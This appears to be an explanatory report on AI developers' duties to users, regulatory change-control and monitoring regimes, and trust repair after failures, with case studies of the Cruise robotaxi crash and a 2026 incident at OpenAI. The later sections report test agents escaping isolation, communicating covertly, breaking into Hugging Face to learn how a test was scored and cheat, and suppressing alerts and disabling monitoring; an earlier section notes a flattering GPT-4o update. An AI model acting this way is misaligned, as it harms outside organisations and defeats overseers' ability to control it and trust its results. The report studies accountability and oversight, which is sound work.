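Candour would require developers to tell users before they change an assistant in any way that matters to them, and to explain why in terms users can understand. Users should be able to keep their conversation history, if possible in a form they can take elsewhere, and should have reasonable time to leave. Good faith would require developers to review each major change internally and keep a written record of their reasons that users and regulators could examine later. If the main reason for a change is the developer's own view of what is good for users, Lange wants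 a stronger justification and, where possible, a setting that lets users choose.

Lange's best evidence that undisclosed changes matter comes from an AI companion app. After an unannounced update altered how the companions behaved, the share of posts about mental health in the app's user community rose about fivefold. The posts suggest that a software change can feel like the loss of a relationship, though they do not measure how many people became ill.

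The duties distinguish several complaints about GPT-4o. OpenAI breached the duty of candour by not announcing the update. Lange treats user satisfaction as an imperfect guide to users' interests, so relying too much on thumbs-up ratings would initially be a failure of care. It would become a breach of loyalty if a company knew about the problem and left it unfixed to keep people engaged, but OpenAI withdrew the update within days.

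The withdrawal was itself a sudden change, without the notice or transition period that Lange recommends. It seems compatible with good faith, because it restored roughly the assistant that people had signed up to use. A strict rule of advance notice would have kept the flattering version running for longer, so developers need an exception for urgent repairs, which they should explain soon afterwards.

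### Objections to the fiduciary account

The directors of a company that develops AI already owe fiduciary duties to its shareholders. If a flattering AI keeps subscribers that an honest one would lose, directors may face conflicting obligations. Lange cites the legal scholars Khan and Pozen, who in 2019 pointed to a similar structural conflict when they objected to an earlier proposal to treat online platforms as fiduciaries. They also doubted that anyone could enforce such duties at that scale, and feared that calling platforms fiduciaries would discourage stronger measures.

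Lange replies that a loyal developer can still make a profit, as long as it does not put its own interests above those of its users. The developer could separate the teams that work on engagement from those that decide how the assistant behaves, and let independent reviewers examine the training. But Lange accepts that these safeguards may not be enough, because the engagement metric can be closely tied to the training objective. A fiduciary who can neither remove a conflict of interest nor stop it from affecting decisions has to give up the activity. For a company whose income depends on how long people use its assistant, that could mean abandoning its business model. Shareholders are unlikely to accept this unless the law requires it of competitors too.

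Lange limits the account to systems that a developer hosts and maintains, and leaves open the case of *open-weight* models, which people can download and run themselves. The developer cannot alter a downloaded copy, so its users are safe from unwanted updates. They are still exposed to changes in the world and to untested uses, and they have to find and fix problems themselves. A hospital with its own engineers might prefer this arrangement, but the bookkeeper would lose the one party with enough data to notice a small decline.

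The duty of care can also conflict with privacy, since a developer that monitors for slow harm has to observe its users more closely. Anthropic's privacy controls slowed its search for the faults in 2025, yet many users would want those controls. Lange answers that real privacy protection limits what care requires, but that a developer may not design a system to avoid learning about harm. Because the difference lies in the developer's motives, Lange wants written records of them.

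The account covers only people who chose to use an assistant. It does not settle what Epic owes patients whom its model scores without their knowledge, even though they are more vulnerable than those users and cannot leave by cancelling a subscription.

### Approving changes in advance and monitoring after sale

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve some changes to a medical device before the developer makes them. *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) is the FDA's guidance on these approvals for devices that use AI. The developer submits a plan with its application to sell the device. As Vecchione explains in *FDA issues guidance on predetermined change control plan*, the plan describes the intended changes, how the developer will make and test them, and what effects they could have. Once the FDA has authorised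 the plan, the developer can make those changes without a new application. Changes outside the plan may still need a new application.

For instance, a company selling a device that detects sepsis could propose to retrain it every year on each hospital's recent patients. The plan might require each new version to score at least 0.80 in every age group before release. If a retrained version scored 0.84 overall but 0.76 in patients over 80, the company could not release it under the plan.

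This makes trust in later versions more reasonable, because the regulator has judged the method of changing the device as well as the original device. But the FDA sees the plan before the results, so it still depends on the developer to run the tests honestly. The tests also cover only the risks that someone thought to include. GPT-4o's April update would have passed under a plan that had no test for flattery. The guidance is not legally enforceable, as Knobbe Martens notes, but a developer that wants to avoid repeated applications has good reason to follow it.

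The European Union's AI Act places more emphasis on what happens after a system goes on sale, and will require providers of high-risk systems to monitor performance in use and report serious incidents. In principle, this monitoring can detect all three kinds of decline, including decline caused by a change in patients that no developer planned. Such a rule could have required Epic to check for falling accuracy across its customers. However, providers will need data from the organisations that use their systems, because they are the ones that learn whether the predictions came true.

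These duties do not apply yet because the Digital Omnibus, a package of amendments in force since July 2026, postponed the high-risk rules. For systems in areas such as employment, education and access to essential services, the rules now start on 2 December 2027 instead of 2 August 2026, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). For AI built into products that already have their own safety laws, they start on 2 August 2028, according to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*.

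Approval in advance and monitoring would work better together. Approval can stop a bad update before it reaches anyone, but it does little when an unchanged system performs worse because the patients are different. Monitoring can reveal that kind of decline, but only after it has begun to affect people. Whether either approach applies depends on what a system is for, so both may exclude an assistant that millions of people ask for personal advice.

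Neither gives users all of the notice and choice that Lange recommends. A hospital can get some of this through a contract that requires the supplier to announce each update and let the hospital run the new version silently before staff rely on it. Individual subscribers usually have to accept the new version or cancel.

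## How developers lose trust and what restores it

After a serious failure, a developer may apologise, deny responsibility, publish an investigation or change its practices. Researchers call these efforts *trust repair*. They have mostly studied trust in machines or in individual people, and an AI company is neither, so their results need testing against real cases.

### How trust in a machine recovers

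*Toward quantifying trust dynamics* (2021) summarises an experiment, published by John Lee and Neville Moray in 1992, in which people ran a simulated pasteurisation plant. The plant had two pumps and a heater, and participants could run each by hand or leave it to an automatic controller. After 10 practice trials, they completed 50 more over three days, rating their trust after each one. On trials 26 and 40, a pump failed to respond accurately.

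*Trust, self-confidence, and operators' adaptation to automation* (Lee, 1992) found that operators' trust grew while the plant worked, fell after a fault and soon recovered, although the fault's effects spread over several trials. Operators also checked automation more often when they distrusted it, which would have helped them notice that it was working again.

Trust is harder to recover when a system performs badly at the start. In later experiments, people who began with a system that was right half the time lost trust in it even as its reliability rose to 100%, while people who began with one that was right 70% of the time came to trust it more as it improved.

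Connor Esterwood and Lionel Robert tested whether a robot could regain people's trust after repeated mistakes. According to Innovation Toronto's *Three strikes and you are out!*, 240 participants worked with a robot that responded to its mistakes with apologies, denials, explanations or promises. The University of Michigan reports that none of these fully restored trust after three mistakes. An apology can still help, and *Trust Development in Military and Civilian Human–Agent Teams* reviews studies in which an artificial agent's expression of regret helped trust recover. But a robot gives up nothing by apologizing, and each new mistake gives people a reason to discount its next apology.

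These experiments concern failures of ability that people could see for themselves, such as the pump's faults, which were visible to its operators. A company, however, can hide a fault from its customers.

### Why dishonesty is harder to repair than incompetence

*Removing the Shadow of Suspicion* (Kim, Ferrin and colleagues, 2004) compared apologies with denials in two experiments about trust between people. In the first, 200 students played a manager hiring a tax accountant. They watched an interview in which the recruiter told the applicant that references from her last job had accused her of filing an incorrect tax return. In one version she was accused of not knowing the tax rules well enough, and in the other of doing it on purpose. She then either apologised and promised it would not happen again, or denied it and blamed office politics.

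An apology generally worked better when she was accused of ignorance, and a denial worked better when she was accused of dishonesty. The difference appeared in how honest the students thought she was, whether they would hire her and how much responsibility they would give her, but not in their ratings of her competence or their general willingness to take a risk on her. Neither response seems to have restored trust completely.

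In the second experiment, 444 students also read a state accountancy board ruling that the applicant was guilty or innocent. The original pattern held on four of the five measures. Students generally trusted her less if the ruling contradicted what she had said. But if she was found guilty of deliberate misfiling, having lied about it barely lowered her ratings further on most measures. Kim and colleagues call this irrational and suggest that managers should reward honesty more.

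Their explanation is that people weigh good and bad conduct differently when they judge honesty than when they judge skill. A skilled accountant can have a bad day, so people conclude little about her skill from one error. But they expect an honest accountant never to cheat, so they take one act of cheating as strong evidence that she is dishonest. Good conduct afterwards does little to change that judgment, because dishonest people can also behave well when it benefits them or when someone is watching.

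A company can lose trust by concealing one fault and need several disclosures to regain it, as an example with invented figures shows. Suppose an observer thinks there is an 80% chance that a company is honest. An honest company conceals a serious fault 2% of the time, perhaps through an employee's error, and a dishonest one 40% of the time. If the company conceals a fault and the observer finds out, the chance that it is honest drops to 0.016 / (0.016 + 0.08), or about 17%. Each serious fault the company later discloses multiplies the odds that it is honest by 0.98 / 0.60, so it takes about six disclosures in a row to return to roughly 80%.

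If regulators watch so closely that even a dishonest company would disclose 95% of its faults, each disclosure multiplies the odds by only 0.98 / 0.95, and the company needs nearly 100 disclosures. Close supervision may make it safe to rely on the company while doing little to show that anyone should trust it without supervision.

*Silence Speaks Volumes* (Ferrin, Kim and colleagues, 2007) found in two laboratory studies that declining to comment was a weak response to either kind of accusation. Silence does not reduce suspicion of guilt, as a denial can, or signal a wish to do better, as an apology can.

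### Repairing trust in an organisation

The students in these experiments had never met the applicant and had little else to go on. An organisation's employees and regulators often know much more, and they may find out whether a denial was true. Gillespie and Dietz, in *Trust Repair After an Organization-Level Failure* (2009), therefore advise organisations not to deny failures for which they are at least partly responsible. They describe four stages of repair:

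1. The organisation quickly acknowledges the failure, expresses regret, announces an investigation and stops any danger it already knows about.
2. It works out what went wrong, including in its management and culture, and publishes the findings.
3. It apologises and compensates people where it was at fault, and reforms whatever contributed to the failure.
4. It checks whether the reforms worked and acts on the results.

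The reforms can constrain bad conduct, through monitoring, penalties or new reporting lines, or demonstrate good qualities, as when a company pays compensation without contesting the claim. Gillespie and Dietz expect constraints to matter more after a failure of integrity because, as Kim and colleagues argue, displays of honesty convince few people who already suspect dishonesty.

Gillespie and Dietz built their theory of how employees regain trust in their employer from earlier research and accounts of real failures, not from an experiment. It deals less with customers or the public. They also recognise that a frank account of an organisation's faults may damage trust further in the short term, a difficulty that matters for AI companies, but they think hiding the findings would do more harm.

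### The Cruise robotaxi

On the night of 2 October 2023, a car with a human driver hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a driverless taxi. The taxi belonged to Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors (GM). The taxi braked, hit her and stopped. Its software then misclassified the collision as a side impact and tried to pull the taxi over, dragging her about 20 feet. She survived with serious injuries.

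The Cruise employees who met officials the next day already knew about the dragging, according to Quinn Emanuel, a law firm that Cruise hired to review its conduct. They planned to let a video of the accident show it. Poor internet connections probably kept some officials from seeing the whole video clearly, and nobody from Cruise mentioned the dragging. Cruise told the press that the taxi had braked hard but left out the dragging.

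The California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV), which issues permits for driverless cars, said it learned of the dragging from another government agency. It received the full video on 13 October and suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October. Its main reasons were that the cars were not safe for the public and that Cruise had misrepresented safety information. Cruise replied that it had shown the DMV the full video at the first meeting. Cruise stopped its driverless service across the country two days after the suspension.

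Quinn Emanuel's report, published in January 2024, attributed what happened in those meetings to poor leadership, bad judgement, an "us versus them" attitude towards regulators and a misunderstanding of what the company owed them. It did not find that Cruise's employees had set out to deceive officials, but Cruise had chosen and paid the firm, so that more favourable conclusion deserves some caution. In November 2024 Cruise admitted to federal prosecutors that it had submitted a false written report, which omitted the dragging, to influence a federal investigation. The admission did not cover the meetings.

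Cruise did much of what Gillespie and Dietz recommend, though only after the suspension. It recalled 950 cars to change their software, published Quinn Emanuel's findings and dismissed nine executives. Its chief executive, Kyle Vogt, resigned. Cruise returned to the roads in 2024 with people on board who could take control. That December, GM stopped funding the robotaxi business, after spending more than $10 billion on it.

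### Was it the crash or the disclosure?

Cruise paid three penalties, totaling about $2.1 million, for withholding or misreporting information about the accident. It paid $112,500 to California's utilities regulator, $1.5 million to the federal road safety agency and $500,000 in the criminal case.

The timing of the suspension is limited evidence that Cruise lost its permits for not telling the DMV everything. The DMV left the permits in place for three weeks after the crash and suspended them 11 days after it received the full video. But the video revealed both that Cruise's account was incomplete and that its car had driven on with a person underneath. Even if Cruise had described the dragging on the first morning, it might still have lost its permits because the car was unsafe. The DMV had already told Cruise to halve its fleet that August, after a collision with a fire engine.

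The cause of the business's end is even harder to establish. GM cited the time and money needed to expand, along with growing competition. The suspension made both problems worse by keeping Cruise off the roads while competitors carried passengers, but GM was losing a great deal of money on robotaxis anyway.

Cruise's incomplete disclosure of the crash probably damaged its relations with regulators more than the crash itself did, although the crash alone could have justified a suspension. The two failures needed different repairs. Engineers could change the software and show in tests that a car now stayed where it was after hitting someone, but they could not show through a software change that Cruise would fully report the next accident.

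### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well some of its models could hack, with certain safeguards switched off. The tests were supposed to keep the models' agents off the open internet, but the agents reached it and, between 11 and 13 July, broke into parts of the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

According to OpenAI's technical report, the company detected suspicious activity on 19 July, told Hugging Face on 20 July that its models were probably responsible, and told the public on 21 July. This was much faster and franker than Cruise's response. However, Hugging Face had disclosed a breach on 16 July and had already contacted the FBI, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. A company that expected investigators to identify it as the source would also have had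 good reason to come forward.

People disagreed about OpenAI's first statement on the Hugging Face breach. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, praised OpenAI's help with the investigation (Axios, *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models*, 2026). The security expert Marcus Hutchins called the statement "a PR announcement first and a mea culpa second" (Straight Arrow, *Publicity stunt or Mea Culpa?*). OpenAI promised a fuller account but at first gave no date, and its president, Greg Brockman, avoided journalists' questions (Fortune, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026).

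The fuller account came on 26 August and included facts that embarrassed the company. In May, an internal team had seen agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission. On 27 June, a monitoring tool raised an alert during a hacking test, and on-call staff advised that the test did not need to stop. On 5 July, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They shut the service down and made repairs, and the hacking tests resumed on 7 July. OpenAI accepts that, in hindsight, some of these signals could have prompted an earlier response.

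METR published its own findings the same day in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), written with a researcher from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to communicate, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have attacked mainly to learn how the test was scored so that they could cheat. Some recognised that the attack went beyond their assigned task and took part anyway.

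OpenAI set the dates and the seven questions that METR could examine, and could redact non-public information. METR says the report notes any redactions that were important to its conclusions. But the review's scope excluded the earlier incidents in training, OpenAI's own investigation and its planned remedies. The report is therefore good evidence of what the agents did during the attack, but it doesn't show that OpenAI has fixed the problem.

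METR also acknowledges that, while drafting, its researchers kept in mind that a harsh report might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in again, although they stand by their conclusions. Commenters on the forum version of *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* objected to the narrow scope and to OpenAI's power to redact. One wanted the kind of access and editorial independence that US transport accident investigators have.

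### A "warning shot", or one company's failure?

OpenAI called the break-in a "warning shot" for the world and evidence of what capable agents can do without proper safeguards, according to *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Other developers can learn from the break-in, but the phrase also shifts attention from OpenAI's decisions, such as resuming the tests on 7 July, to a danger everyone shares. Gillespie and Dietz expect an apology to work less well when an organisation blames outside circumstances.

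OpenAI plans to make its tests more secure and isolated, monitor agents' reasoning more closely, change its training, and create a central process for responding to incidents. It also says it deactivated and encrypted the internal model responsible for most of the attack. In November it let outside assessors in, on the limited terms described earlier.

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026. The state alleges that the company misled the public about safety and allowed its agents to enter other organisations' systems without permission. It also calls OpenAI's testing a public nuisance, meaning a danger to the community. Several of the facts in the case come from OpenAI itself, but the most serious claims are still allegations.

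| Claim | Basis |
|---|---|
| About 700 agents joined the attack | METR's finding, from records that OpenAI supplied |
| OpenAI could have acted on some earlier signals | OpenAI's own report |
| OpenAI lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing | OpenAI's account to the attorney general, according to the complaint |
| OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment | California's allegation |
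| OpenAI's public statements about safety were deceptive | California's allegation |

Bonta has called the break-in "only one of 80 known incidents". IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* points out that the 80 were cases OpenAI reported, not confirmed cyberattacks. It adds that no court has ruled on whether OpenAI broke the law.

OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said California's lawsuit seems to single out the company over a problem every major AI lab has identified. He said OpenAI takes the problem seriously, has published detailed and independent reports, has strengthened its safeguards and will keep working with the attorney general (Associated Press, *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack*, 2026).

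The two sides disagree partly about what kind of failure this was. OpenAI describes a failure of ability, in which its controls did not keep up with its models. Bonta describes a failure of integrity, in which the company put growth ahead of safety and misled people about it. In Kim and colleagues' study, students judged the same incorrect tax return very differently depending on which kind of failure they were told it was. If the court accepts Bonta's account, better technical controls will probably do less to restore trust in OpenAI.

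California wants a judge to order changes at OpenAI and make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. It also seeks $2,500 from each defendant for each violation. If a court counted 80 violations against each of the two named defendants, the penalties would total only $400,000. The state may count violations differently, but court-ordered changes could matter much more to OpenAI than a penalty of that size.

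The US Federal Trade Commission confirmed in October 2026 that it had subpoenaed OpenAI and Anthropic over possible violations of consumer protection law. A subpoena is a demand for evidence and does not mean either company has done anything wrong.

OpenAI's own admissions have become part of the lawsuit against it, the kind of short-term harm from candour that Gillespie and Dietz predicted. Other developers may decide to disclose less as a result. A court or regulator could reduce that risk by treating faults a company reports voluntarily more leniently than faults it hides, much as Kim and colleagues advise managers to do.

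### Which repairs can outsiders check?

Outsiders can check a company's repair most easily when someone else holds the evidence or when they can test the result themselves. Several of the measures at Cruise and OpenAI meet neither condition.

| Measure | What outsiders could check | What would remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| Cruise's software recall | Whether a car stays still after a staged collision | How it handles accidents that nobody has staged |
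| New managers at Cruise | Who left and who replaced them | Whether staff would report the next accident fully |
| OpenAI's notice to Hugging Face | When Hugging Face received it | When someone at OpenAI first suspected the cause |
| Deactivating OpenAI's internal model | Little, without access to OpenAI's computers | Whether similar models are still in use |
| Better isolation and monitoring at OpenAI | Whether assessors can get out, and how quickly staff notice | Whether more capable agents could find another way |

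The monitoring particularly needs an outside test, because a published description would not show whether agents can switch it off. According to the Associated Press, California says in its complaint that in early October OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress alerts and disable monitoring.

Assessors could run unannounced drills in which a harmless program imitates an agent trying to escape. They would record whether staff noticed, how long they took to stop the test and whether they told the right people. After ten successes in a row, assessors could be 95% confident that the developer catches at least 74% of such attempts. Showing a catch rate of at least 95% with the same confidence would take 59 successes in a row. The result would apply only to escapes like the ones imitated.

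Honest reporting is harder to test, because outsiders do not know what a company has left out. One solution is to take away the company's choice about what to report. The DMV could require robotaxi operators to automatically hand over the complete recording of every collision. AI developers could send records of serious incidents to an outside body as the incidents occur, with customers' data and details useful to attackers removed. Someone outside the company would still have to check that the records were complete.

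A company can also offer this access before anyone forces it to. Gillespie and Dietz cite research in which organisations regained more trust when they introduced monitoring and penalties voluntarily than when they were forced to, because people may attribute forced compliance to fear of punishment.
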